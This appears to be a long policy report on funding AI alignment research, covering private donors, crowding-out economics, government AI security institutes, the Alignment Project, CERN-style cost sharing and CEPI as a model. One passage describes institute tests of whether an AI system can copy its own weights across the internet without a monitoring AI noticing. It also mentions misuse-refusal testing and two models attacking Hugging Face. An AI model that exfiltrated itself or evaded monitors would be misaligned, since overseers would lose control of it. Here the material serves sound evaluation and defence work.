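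The OpenAI Foundation's figure is the least certain. The foundation is a nonprofit whose stake in OpenAI was worth roughly $130 billion in December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI’s Foundation to Donate $40.5 Million to US Nonprofits* (2025) shows that the foundation's 2025 grants went to community causes such as job training and veterans' mental health. The foundation then announced that it would spend $1 billion on AI-related causes in 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Nonprofit Names Leaders, Aims to Spend $1 Billion in 2026* (2026). Much of that is for the life sciences. The foundation's "AI resilience" programme, described in its *Resilience in the age of AI*, covers the safety of AI models but also biosecurity, cyber security and the effects of AI on young people.

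AI companies' own safety teams are missing from the table because companies rarely publish what those teams cost. They do announce their outside grants. OpenAI gave $7.5 million to a British government programme (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*), and Thinking Machines Lab offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its model-training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026). A company's internal team could easily cost more than all its outside grants. If a company employs 200 alignment researchers and each costs $1 million a year in pay and computing, the team costs $200 million a year. Several teams of that size would cost as much as Coefficient spends, though the companies might keep some of the results secret.

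### Resolution

Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, of $160 million, went to Resolution, a nonprofit that started in June 2026 and received the money a month later. Its leader, Geoffrey Irving, was previously chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million is a base grant, and the other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing power the work needs.

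Resolution plans to have AI systems do much of the research. These systems can suggest ideas faster than people can test them, and an idea may score well in an experiment for the wrong reasons. Resolution therefore wants to rely heavily on mathematical theory, since a proof can show which ideas are worth pursuing without hundreds of experiments. Companies have least reason to fund this kind of exploratory work, and the results will be a public good if Resolution publishes them.

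Pirate Wires' *Resolution lands $160M commitment* (2026) compares the grant to Elon Musk's donations to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit, which were about a quarter as large. The grant nearly equals the £120 million ($161 million) that the British government added to its institute's funding in October 2026, and it is more than ten times CAISI's annual budget.

Comparing a multi-year grant with an annual budget is a little unfair to governments. If Resolution spends the whole $160 million over three years, it will spend about $53 million a year. The British institute's budget for 2025–26 is about $89 million, but much of that goes to testing. If a quarter goes to alignment research, the same guess used earlier for the October money, the institute spends about $22 million a year on alignment, less than half of Resolution's annual spending.

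### When one funder's money replaces another's

A large private donor could lead governments to spend less on alignment research, and the reverse could also happen. *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986), by the economists Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian, proves that under some conditions government spending on a public good reduces private giving by the same amount, so the total doesn't change.

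Two hypothetical foundations each have $90 million to divide between alignment research and their other causes. They care how much alignment research gets done, but not who pays for it. If each gives to alignment until total alignment funding equals the amount it has left for its other causes, each gives $30 million. Alignment research then receives $60 million, and each foundation has $60 million left.

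Now the government taxes each of the two foundations $10 million and spends the $20 million on alignment research. Each foundation then has $80 million, so it gives $20 million and again keeps $60 million. Total spending on the research is still $60 million, because the foundations have cut their giving by the $20 million that the government added.

This depends on who pays the tax and how much they pay:

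| Source of the government's money | Government spends | Each foundation gives | Total for alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government spending | 0 | $30m | $60m |
| $10m from each foundation | $20m | $20m | $60m |
| $20m from people who give nothing | $20m | $23.3m | $66.7m |
| $40m from each foundation | $80m | 0 | $80m |

When the money comes from people who weren't giving, total funding rises by only a third of what the government spends. When the government takes more from the foundations than they were giving, they can't fully offset its spending by cutting their donations, because donations can't fall below zero. The third row is the most realistic, because few of the taxpayers who would pay for an alignment programme donate to alignment research themselves.

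In the same model, private giving can also displace government funding. Suppose the second funder is a government that makes decisions in the same way, and the first foundation's wealth rises by $30 million. The foundation gives $20 million more and the government gives $10 million less, so half of the extra private money replaces public money.

Donors usually care who gives. The economist James Andreoni argued in 1990 that people get satisfaction, which he called "warm glow", from the act of giving. A donor who feels it won't see government money as a perfect substitute for her own, so she will cut her giving by less than a dollar for each dollar the government spends. Donors may also want control over the research, or think that the government is funding the wrong kind.

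Coefficient may fit the theory better than most donors, because it looks for causes that others neglect. Its chief executive, Alexander Berger, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that Coefficient doesn't spend more on American democracy partly because that cause is less neglected. By the same reasoning, it would probably move some money out of alignment research if governments began to fund the field well.

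### What studies of crowding out find

The evidence is mixed on whether government funding reduces private donations. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Arjen de Wit and René Bekkers found that in experiments, an extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average. In studies of real-world data, donations rose by about 6 cents. One likely reason for the difference is that experimenters tell people exactly how much the "government" has given, while few real donors know or check.

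Charities also respond to government grants. Andreoni and Payne (2011) studied more than 8,000 American charities and found that a grant reduced private donations by about 75% of its value. Nearly all of the drop came from charities then doing less fundraising, not from donors deciding they were no longer needed. This finding may not apply to an alignment nonprofit with one large funder, which may not do much public fundraising in the first place.

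University research is a closer comparison. Lauren Lanahan, Alexandra Graddy-Reed and Maryann Feldman (2016) found that a 1% increase in federal research funding at American universities was associated with about a 0.4% increase in nonprofit funding. A government grant may attract other funders by convincing them that a project is good, or by paying for equipment that makes further work cheaper. The association may also arise because exciting fields attract both kinds of money, although the study tried to account for this.

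All these studies are about how private donors respond to governments. For alignment, the question is more often whether governments spend less because donors are paying, and there has been little sign of that recently. Coefficient's commitments rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, while CAISI's basic budget stayed at about $10 million. Britain increased its institute's funding three months after Resolution got its grant.

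But governments might have spent more without the donors. The lower of the two rough estimates of the best total spending for the United States was $3.4 billion a year, including private money. Donors may give $1.8 billion in 2026, which would leave $1.6 billion for governments and companies, about nine times what the American government spends on the broadest count. Donors could then account for more than half of the apparent shortfall in 2026, but only about 15% at their 2025 level of giving, which is closer to what Congress knew when it set the 2026 budget. If the best total is $34 billion, donors account for about 5% even at the 2026 level.

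Smaller countries have a stronger reason to rely on American donors. Britain has about a fifth of America's population, so if it values each life as highly as America does, the lower estimate of the best total spending for Britain is about $680 million. Private donors alone will give more than that in 2026, so a British government that accepted the estimate and considered only its own residents' safety would spend nothing. Britain increased its budget instead. British ministers may think the danger is greater or that private research is a poor substitute for their own, or they may want the influence an institute brings.

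### Preparing the way for governments

Donors sometimes fund work that helps governments do more. By the time it changed its name, Open Philanthropy had given more than $580 million to build the field of AI safety, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Berger argued in 2024 that without this work, fewer people with AI experience would have been ready to help when ChatGPT became popular, and policymakers would have acted more slowly. He has an interest in believing this, and nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise. But governments did have to hire AI experts quickly, and donors had spent years paying to train them.

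Some donors try to protect public programmes directly. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, funded polling and communications to defend Britain's AI safety institutions while they were politically vulnerable. It reasoned that defending them would cost far less than rebuilding them. If a small grant like this saves even part of the institute's £60 million annual budget, it will raise total spending more than giving the same money to research would. Donors who make such grants are also trying to influence how a government spends taxes, which some voters may dislike.

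In other cases donors already fund work that a public body might do. After two of OpenAI's models attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, a nonprofit that Coefficient had given $36 million the previous November. Berger told Smith that Redwood's work clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy. Redwood depended on OpenAI's permission, whereas a government agency investigating an air crash can demand evidence.

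Epoch's work overlaps with the government's even more clearly. IFP's plan for an expanded CAISI budgeted $13.7 million a year for tracking AI progress and testing systems, while Coefficient's grant to Epoch averages nearly $23 million a year. A legislator could reasonably ask why taxpayers should pay for similar work. Epoch can't see classified information or test whatever the government chooses, but it publishes its findings, which CAISI has reportedly had to stop doing for leading models.

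### Competition for staff

Privately funded organisations can also weaken public research by hiring its staff. Resolution's founders include the British institute's chief scientist and several members of its alignment team. Berger said government institutes have struggled to keep staff, and Resolution offers pay well above the norm for nonprofits and universities. The organisation wants 40 to 80 employees within two years. If it reaches 60, and 15 of them would otherwise have done equally good work for governments, it will have added 45 researchers to the field rather than 60.

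Nonprofits lose people to companies. Joe Carlsmith spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, much of it studying the risks of advanced AI. In late 2025 he left to help design the character of Anthropic's chatbot, as he explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). Resolution admits it can't match the shares that leading AI companies offer.

Moves like these aren't always a loss. A researcher may get more done at Resolution, with more computing power and fewer rules, and someone inside a company can get a method adopted. But more private funding doesn't immediately increase the number of experienced researchers, so some of the money will go into higher salaries for people already in the field.

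### A few donors with AI wealth

On the figures above, Coefficient provides more than half of all private AI safety funding in 2026. Coefficient, Longview and the OpenAI Foundation together provide about 90%. If Coefficient's staff think a line of research is unpromising, supporters of that research have few other sources of large grants.

The smaller donors have different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, is interested in restricting AI through measures such as speed limits and off-switches. Macroscopic Ventures focuses on AI misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between AI systems. Schmidt Sciences favours academic research. Some organisations can draw on several funders. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn's fund among the research group's main supporters, but Resolution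 currently has only one funder.

Many donors' wealth also depends on the companies whose products alignment researchers study. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* reports that the company has pledged 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at that valuation, and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Before the listing, Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated that share sales by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in charitable assets. If donors spent a tenth of that each year and gave 5% of that spending to AI safety, private funding for AI safety would roughly double from its 2026 level.

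AI researchers who donate may choose causes other than alignment. Woo notes in *What the Anthropic IPO Could Mean for Shrimp Welfare* that many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, a movement that looks for neglected ways to do good. Its supporters have long funded AI safety, but also animal welfare and global health.

Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. A crash could cut budgets at short notice. In November, Chen (2026) asked in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* how likely the leading companies were to lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted said that Anthropic's chatbot had put the chance at 10%, and that their own guess would have been higher, if anything. Chen suspects that Moskovitz and Tallinn have also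 invested heavily in AI.

Such a crash would hurt some donors less than others. If the OpenAI Foundation's $130 billion fell by 80%, the foundation would still have $26 billion, about 100 times what it may give to AI safety in 2026. Smaller donors with most of their money in one company might have to stop giving. Another of Chen's commenters suggested that safety funding would matter less after a crash, because AI progress would probably have slowed. That seems right if investors have learned that the technology is disappointing, but it is wrong if the value has merely moved to a competitor.

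The conflict of interest may be harder to deal with than the risk of a crash. A donor who holds shares in an AI company could lose money if researchers persuade governments to restrict its products. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) describes concerns that the foundation remains too close to OpenAI to be independent. In September 2026 the foundation added Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once led safety work at the American institute, to its board. He brings expertise, but most of the foundation's wealth is still in one company. Coefficient is further removed from the AI companies, and Berger rejects the label "Anthropic Foundation", but its popularity with Anthropic's executives could make it more dependent on them in future.

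Voters have no say over this money. No official checks Coefficient's progress the way NASA's inspector general checks the asteroid survey. Outsiders can't count all of Coefficient's grants, because the *AI safety funder bulletin* had no total for those that Coefficient hadn't made public.

### Speed and tolerance of risk

Donors don't answer to voters, so they can also fund work that elections discourage. Berger thinks philanthropy is best suited to causes that have a strong ethical case but neither majority support nor a market. Alignment research fits that description well. Open Philanthropy began funding it about a decade ago, when many people thought the idea was strange.

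Donors can also act much faster than legislatures. Coefficient confirmed the $160 million six weeks after its first conversation with Resolution. It took 12 days to approve $10 million for an institute where the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the main investigator. Congress had not settled the 2027 budget two months into the financial year.

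Fast decisions with few checks will produce some expensive mistakes. A donor can afford them if a few successes are valuable enough, as they might be in exploratory research, where most projects will fail. But some mistakes could also increase the danger from AI. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI, then a small nonprofit laboratory. OpenAI later did important alignment research, but it also released ChatGPT and sped up the race to build more powerful systems. It is still unclear whether the grant made the world safer.

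Money may no longer be the main limit on the field. Coefficient Giving reports that there are more promising projects than people to work on them, and that a shortage of its own staff most limits its impact. If so, another $1 billion in government research grants would achieve less than the first $1 billion from donors did. Governments could do more by training researchers, since a young scientist may need years of support before Resolution or anyone else would hire her. They can also require companies to give outside researchers access to their models, which no donor can do.

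## National institutes and joint grant programmes

Several governments have set up AI security institutes, and a few now fund alignment research together. Other countries can use an institute's published results for free, so publication gives them no reason to help pay for the research. To reduce this free riding, governments have to agree to share the cost.

### What the institutes do

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes itself as the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* lists six areas of risk: hacking, dangerous science, other crime, manipulation of people, wider effects on society, and AI systems that act without meaningful human oversight. Only the work on oversight is mainly about alignment.

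Researchers studying criminal misuse of AI wrote requests for help with offences such as embezzlement, reworded them to make a large set, and gave them to various models. Another model graded each answer as a refusal, an unhelpful reply or substantial help. This tests safeguards against misuse rather than alignment.

To study oversight, the institute built 50 tasks that test whether an AI system could copy itself across the internet. In one, the system has to do a legitimate job while copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) without a second AI noticing. A system that succeeds has a dangerous ability but may have no tendency to use it. The institute also studies whether models are inclined to take such actions, which is closer to alignment research.

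Much of this testing serves national purposes. The institute shares its findings with British officials, the American government and national security partners, and considers some of its work too sensitive to publish. Cavanaugh and Singer (2026) report in *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* that the institute was the only body outside the United States to get early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026. They argue that such access helps Britain's security and economy. Britain keeps most of those benefits, so it has a reason to pay for testing regardless of what other countries do.

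Some of the institute's work, including its free testing software, Inspect, benefits everyone. Britain also brought together more than 100 experts to write the International AI Safety Report, advised by a panel that more than 30 governments helped choose.

### The international network

In November 2024, nine countries and the European Union formed the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The AI Security Institute lists the countries as Australia, Canada, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

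The members met in San Diego in December 2025 and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name leaves out "safety", which the British and American institutes had already dropped from their own names.

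The network now concentrates on how to test models. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* announced the members' list of recommended practices and open questions for automated tests. The AI Security Institute reports that the members met again in Seoul in 2026, alongside a machine-learning conference.

Sharing methods can save money. If ten members of the network would each spend $5 million developing the same test, one of them could develop it for everyone and save the group $45 million. But each would prefer that another member paid the $5 million. Members could settle who pays by setting up a common research fund, but the network has not announced one.

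In April 2026, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said the country would also work on AI security with other "middle powers" such as France, Germany and Canada. Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026) reports that other countries had become interested after the British institute showed that a Mythos model could exploit security weaknesses. Kendall said this cooperation would not weaken Britain's relationship with the United States, where five companies control about 70% of the world's AI computing power. The plan was to share lessons about testing, and Reuters mentions no joint research budget.

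### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project, which UK AISI launched in July 2025, is the closest thing to an international fund for alignment research. It began with just over £15 million and nine partners, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute launches international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The partners included Canada's AI safety institute, two British research funders, two AI and cloud companies, and several private donors. Six more joined in February 2026, when total funding reached £27 million.

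Only some partners' contributions are public. Government of Canada (2025) announced how much its institute would pay, and Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported that Anthropic would supply computing resources.

| Partner | Joined | Reported contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Canada's AI safety institute | July 2025 | C$1m (about £0.55m) |
| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5m in cloud computing credits |
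| Anthropic | July 2025 | Computing resources, no amount given |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6m grant |
| Microsoft, Australia's AI safety institute and three others | February 2026 | No individual amounts given |

OpenAI therefore gave about ten times as much as the Canadian government. The project can also give researchers credits to use companies' models online, but these normally cover only models already on sale. Private investors offer start-ups separate funding in exchange for shares.

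Researchers in any country could apply for a grant, typically of between £50,000 and £1 million. They first sent a short proposal, which had to meet five criteria: relevance, feasibility, originality, usefulness of the results, and the team's ability to deliver. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that the institute received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and shortlisted 101. Each shortlisted team then spent several weeks improving its plan with one of the institute's researchers. A separate panel assessed the final versions, so nobody judged a proposal they had helped write.

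The project funded 60 proposals, about one in 13 applications. The successful teams work in eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the £27 million includes computing credits, the average award is worth about £450,000 in cash and credits combined.

Many of the grants pay for exploratory work that companies have little reason to fund. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training method whose results should be easier to predict. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are applying the theory of incentives to the control of AI systems. They are studying, for example, whether making a system forget things could influence its behaviour.

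These projects are short, however. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommends four to six months for projects the institute funds directly, and six to 24 months for the programme in general. Ten years of work on a theoretical problem would depend on repeated renewals.

The Alignment Project is only partly a pooled fund. Its partners share one application process, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allows each funder to score proposals by its own criteria, and researchers sign agreements with whichever funders pay them. Researchers own what they produce, and the project gets a free licence to use it, but any limits on publication depend on the funder and the type of work. A start-up with private investors may want to keep a method secret, in which case the method would not be a public good.

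The programme's future is also uncertain. In February 2026 the British government promised a second round that summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* later said that a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. The loss of alignment staff to Resolution may be part of the reason. The institute expects to offer other academic grants.

### Whether the partners' money is additional

A partner's money is additional if it would not otherwise have gone to alignment research. Canada's contribution may be only partly additional, because the four projects it pays for belong to a research programme that the Canadian institute already funds through CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). The projects are all in Canada, and each receives C$165,000 for a year, with a possible second year.

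That programme had C$27 million before the Alignment Project began. Lowey (2025), in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*, reports that the programme would focus at first on current and emerging risks rather than possible threats from AI to humanity's survival. The partnership may therefore have moved money towards alignment without increasing Canada's total spending on AI safety. If all C$1 million came from the existing programme, and a quarter of it would have gone to alignment anyway, alignment research gained C$750,000 and other safety research lost the same amount.

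OpenAI's grant almost certainly increased the number of projects. OpenAI says it had no influence over the selection and that its money paid for more of the proposals reviewers had already approved. At the average award, its £5.6 million would pay for about 12 projects. There is no sign that OpenAI cut its own alignment research to pay for the grant, which would have made the grant less valuable. OpenAI also says that outside researchers are often as well placed as companies to do theoretical work, so the grant could support research the company would not have done itself.

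UK AISI has tried to avoid paying for work that others would fund. According to the UK government (2025), its earlier Challenge Fund gave priority to projects that would not happen without its support. For the Alignment Project, UK AISI chose research areas that it thought the AI safety community underrated. Grants in these areas are more likely to add to the total amount of research, whichever funder provides the money.

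None of the published terms makes one government's contribution depend on another's. If Britain and Canada had split the original £15 million in proportion to national income, Canada would have paid about £5.6 million, ten times what it gave.

### Sharing costs as CERN does

In 2023, Ho and colleagues proposed a much larger effort, an "AI Safety Project" that would bring together leading researchers and engineers and give them computing power and advanced models. They compared it to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and ITER, an international nuclear fusion project in France. They also thought a planned British task force might become an international research effort, but it became Britain's national institute instead.

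CERN's founding convention bases each member country's contribution on its average net national income over the latest three years with available figures. If three members had average incomes of $4 trillion, $3 trillion and $1 trillion, and the laboratory needed $80 million from them, they would pay $40 million, $30 million and $10 million.

The council of member countries can also cap the percentage that any one member pays. With a cap of 45%, the largest country in this example would pay $36 million. The others would split the remaining $44 million in proportion to their incomes, paying $33 million and $11 million.

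A formula like this can remove the incentive to underpay. Suppose a country receives a share s of the benefit from alignment research and pays a share c of the cost. If one more dollar in the joint budget brings the world B dollars of benefit, the country gains sB and pays c. It therefore wants a larger budget as long as

B > c / s

A country whose share of the cost equals its share of the benefit wants the joint budget to grow until B falls to 1, which is Samuelson's condition for the global optimum. In the earlier worked example, a country with 26% of the value stopped spending at 1.1% of world income when it paid alone. If it paid only 26 cents of each dollar, it would want a joint budget of 20.6% of world income, the global optimum.

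The formula doesn't give every country a reason to join. If a country with 5% of the value stayed out of the agreement while everyone else joined, the members would choose a budget of 19.8% of world income instead of 20.6%. The country would save about 27 times as much as it lost from the smaller budget.

CERN partly overcomes this problem by giving its members benefits they don't have to share. Their companies can compete for its contracts, their citizens can get jobs there, and their governments vote on its plans. An alignment laboratory could offer similar benefits and still publish its findings for everyone.

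Disagreement about the size of the risk would be harder to resolve. If one government thinks the danger is a fifth as large as the others do, it will want to stop spending when the others believe another dollar would still bring $5 of benefit. A long-term agreement could still help a government that has already decided to pay to keep paying, because cutting its contribution would mean breaking a promise to other countries.

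The European Union, as host, covers about 45% of ITER's costs and the other six members about 9% each, mostly by supplying parts rather than cash. Some members of an alignment laboratory could similarly supply computing power or access to models. That would suit the United States, which has more of both than other countries, but members would have to agree on how to value those contributions.

### The Venice proposal

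A common fund would not need a new laboratory. Chinese and Western scientists who met in Venice in September 2024 for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a recurring series, proposed a set of "Global AI Safety and Verification Funds". Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for independent research, and the funds would eventually grow to a significant fraction of world spending on AI research and development. The proposal has no formula like CERN's for dividing the cost.

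Besides basic safety research, the money would fund methods for checking claims about AI systems without exposing secrets. A government could use these, for example, to confirm that a company ran a safety test and got the result it reported. Similar methods might later allow countries to check each other's claims. Bucknall and colleagues think verification is one of the areas where rivals can most easily cooperate. It could also make other agreements easier to enforce.

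### Staff, secrecy and access to models

Ho and colleagues, several of whom worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, doubt that moving safety researchers out of leading AI companies would be worthwhile. A researcher at a company can work on its newest systems, and, as with Resolution, a new employer adds little to the field by hiring people who were already doing useful work.

Grants can avoid some of this competition by bringing in researchers from other fields. Bergemann and Morris can apply economics to alignment without leaving their universities, and the Alignment Project has also funded mathematicians and cognitive scientists. A fund like the one proposed in Venice could do this on a larger scale. But some problems need a large team of engineers working together, which is a better reason for a laboratory than the need for more researchers.

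Secrecy would restrict what a laboratory could study. A company might refuse to show its newest model to staff from a dozen countries, especially if some were rivals. The laboratory could keep visitors away from the most sensitive systems, but then members would pay for research that their own scientists could not check. Theoretical work avoids most of these problems because a proof about a training method need not reveal any company's model.

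The middle powers could start a joint grant programme without the United States or China. If France, Germany and Canada each matched the share of national income that Britain spends on its institute, the four countries together would spend roughly $300 million a year. That is far more than the Alignment Project has, though they would need some of the money for national testing. Excluding the two leading AI powers would reduce distrust within the group, but those governments have the most influence over leading developers.

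Ho and colleagues list access to models as one of the main obstacles to their proposal. Even Britain depends largely on voluntary agreements with companies for this access. A group of middle powers might negotiate better terms than any member could alone, because companies want to sell to all of them. The group could also pay for access, though a company might not sell early access to an unreleased model at any price.

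## Pooled vaccine funding through CEPI as a model

Governments already share the cost of research on one neglected global danger, epidemics, through the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which operates at about a hundred times the scale of the Alignment Project. CEPI pools money from governments, foundations and companies to develop vaccines that have few paying customers but target diseases that could cause epidemics.

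### Why governments founded it

By 2005, Canadian government scientists had an Ebola vaccine that protected monkeys. Ebola outbreaks were rare and mostly hit poor countries, so companies had little reason to pay for trials in people. The vaccine was still almost untested in humans when an epidemic began in West Africa in 2014. In 2015, a trial in Guinea showed that it worked, but most of the epidemic's more than 11,000 deaths had already occurred.

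Public money had paid for the early research, and governments would have bought a finished vaccine, but funding was lacking for the work in between, turning a promising laboratory result into a tested product. In 2015 the vaccine experts Stanley Plotkin, Adel Mahmoud and Jeremy Farrar proposed a global fund of about $2 billion to pay for that work. Norway, India, the Gates Foundation, the Wellcome Trust and the World Economic Forum founded CEPI and launched it at Davos in January 2017.

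### How the money comes in

CEPI asks for money in five-year rounds, called replenishments, and donors pledge an amount for the whole period. Unlike CERN, it has no formula for dividing the cost, so each government decides how much to give.

| Period | Amount sought | Amount raised |
|---|---|---|
| 2017–2021 | $1bn | $460m at launch, about $750m by 2019 |
| 2022–2026 | $3.5bn | About $1.5bn at a summit in March 2022 |
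| 2027–2031 | $3.6bn | $1.1bn early on, then $240m in September 2026 |

CEPI also raised emergency money for Covid-19, which the table leaves out.

The Gates Foundation and Wellcome each gave $100 million at CEPI's launch, together 43% of the total. Japan and Norway provided most of the rest, and Germany gave a smaller sum. In 2022 the two foundations gave $300 million, about 20% of what the summit raised. Governments therefore paid a larger share as the fund grew.

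Devex, a news site about international aid, reports that the $1.1 billion for the latest round consists of early pledges and money carried over from the foundations' previous funding. CEPI (2026) has since announced pledges of $106 million from Norway and up to $134 million from Britain, along with a pledge from Ethiopia. These sums bring the total to at least 37% of the target.

Norway has also used vaccine bonds to get money to CEPI sooner. A government signs a binding promise to pay a fixed amount over several years. The International Finance Facility for Immunisation, which governments set up for this purpose, then sells bonds to investors, passes on the proceeds at once, and repays the investors as the government's payments arrive. In 2019 it raised 600 million kroner (about $70 million) for CEPI this way.

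The bonds make pledged money available sooner but don't add to it. At 4% interest, a promise of $20 million a year for ten years would provide about $162 million today. The bonds also make it harder for a later government to cancel the payments, which could matter as much as getting the money sooner.

### How CEPI chooses and pays

The World Health Organization keeps a list of diseases that could cause emergencies and lack good vaccines or treatments. CEPI began with three of them, Lassa fever, Nipah and MERS, and invited companies and universities to submit proposals. It usually backs several candidates for the same disease, made with different technologies, because most will fail.

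CEPI's contracts cover one or more stages of development. Gouglas and colleagues estimated in 2018 that taking one vaccine from animal studies to the end of early human trials costs $31 million to $68 million if nothing goes wrong. Committing that much to every candidate at the outset would waste a lot of money, so CEPI can stop funding any that do badly. For example, the Egyptian company Minapharm will get up to $16.5 million to take an Ebola vaccine through laboratory work and a first human trial, according to CEPI's *African Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine candidate to be advanced to clinical trials* (2026). CEPI would decide separately whether to fund a larger trial.

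In return for funding, recipients must publish trial results and make the vaccine available to people at risk at an affordable price. If a company abandons a vaccine or won't supply it, CEPI's contracts can let someone else take it over. CEPI loosened its general policy on these terms in 2018 after companies objected, and Médecins Sans Frontières criticised it for giving up too much. A fund can't dictate terms to large companies if it needs them more than they need its money.

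### Covid-19 and the 100 Days Mission

CEPI made its first Covid-19 grants on 23 January 2020, less than two weeks after Chinese scientists published the virus's genome. It promised up to $388 million for Novavax's vaccine and helped pay for the Oxford–AstraZeneca one. KFF's *The Trump Administration’s Foreign Aid Review* (2025), a fact sheet from an American health research organisation, credits CEPI with helping to develop seven licensed Covid-19 vaccines.

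CEPI deserves more credit for some of the vaccines it funded than for others. It gave Moderna a small early grant for its Covid-19 vaccine, but the US government paid for most of the development. Some other vaccines CEPI funded failed, including one that the University of Queensland abandoned after it made volunteers test falsely positive for HIV.

Regulators first approved a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine 326 days after the virus's genome was published. CEPI now wants vaccines ready for approval within 100 days of identifying a new threat, a goal that G7 and G20 leaders have endorsed as the "100 Days Mission". The 2026 Ebola outbreak is testing that goal. The Bundibugyo virus, a relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic, is causing the outbreak.

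| Days since officials declared the outbreak | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 (15 May) | No vaccine designed for the virus has reached human trials |
| 28 (12 June) | The United States promises CEPI $50m for vaccines and treatments |
| 70 (24 July) | Oxford announces the first human dose of its vaccine |
| 100 (23 August) | The mission's target date |
| 199 (30 November) | Oxford's vaccine enters a trial of whether it prevents the disease |

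The dates come from Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026), Ammon News' *US to provide $50 mln more in funding to counter Ebola outbreak* (2026) and CEPI's *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC* (2026). Over the last 171 of those days, confirmed cases in the Democratic Republic of the Congo rose from 676 to more than 12,100, and confirmed deaths from 136 to nearly 6,000.

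CEPI has therefore missed the target by a wide margin. Mark Lucera, its director of strategy, points out that the 100 days begin only once someone has detected and characterised the threat (Lucera (2026), in *From pandemic to preparedness*). That doesn't excuse the miss here, because the table counts from the declaration and so already excludes the time the virus spread undetected. Still, Oxford went from an idea to a human trial in only eight weeks. It reused the technology behind its Covid-19 vaccine, and CEPI says earlier spending on adaptable technologies sped up the whole response.

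A pooled fund can still neglect a problem when its members rank other problems higher. Scientists had known about the Bundibugyo virus since 2007 and had a licensed vaccine for its better-known relative, but no company expected to make money from a Bundibugyo vaccine, and CEPI hadn't got one into human trials either.

### Whether pooling reduced free riding

CEPI's donors and their partners number more than 30, while nearly every country benefits from stopping epidemics. Most governments give nothing. Among those that do pay, contributions vary widely relative to income:

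| Five-year pledge | Amount | Payment per year for each $1m of national income |
|---|---|---|
| Norway, 2027–2031 | $106m | Nearly $40 |
| Japan, 2022–2026 | $300m | About $14 |
| United Kingdom, 2022–2026 | £160m | About $13 |
| United Kingdom, 2027–2031 | Up to £100m | About $7 |
| United States, 2022–2026 | $150m | About $1 |

The United States has paid CEPI more than it pledged. But its $217 million since 2020 is only about 6% of what CEPI has received, according to KFF, while the country has about 26% of the world's income.

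Olson's theory predicts the opposite pattern, with the largest country paying more than its share. Norway may give more because it hosts CEPI's headquarters, values its reputation as a donor and has a tradition of generous foreign aid. The American figure is misleading on its own because the United States also spent more than $10 billion on Covid-19 vaccines through its own programme, and people in other countries later used several of them. A country that contributes little to a pool isn't necessarily free riding on the research.

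Recent American behaviour looks more like a domestic failure. Congress has kept appropriating money for CEPI, but the Trump administration has released none of this regular funding, and other governments' generosity doesn't explain why. The United States hasn't formally withdrawn from CEPI, which wasn't among the 66 international organisations that the president left in January 2026, and the $50 million for Ebola came five months later.

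Britain's maximum pledge is more than a third lower than its last one. Ministers described the new money as in the national interest, but Britain had already decided in 2025 to cut its overall aid budget.

CEPI sets its own fundraising targets, so missing one doesn't prove that donors are free riding. One can instead compare the cost of its plan with the losses it might prevent. The plan would cost $720 million a year, and CEPI cites an estimate that future pandemics could cost the world an average of more than $700 billion a year. If the United States suffered 26% of those losses, it could fund the whole plan and break even if its own losses fell by about 0.4%. Nobody knows whether CEPI would achieve that. But if a government believed it would, it shouldn't let the plan go unfunded just because other countries were paying too little.

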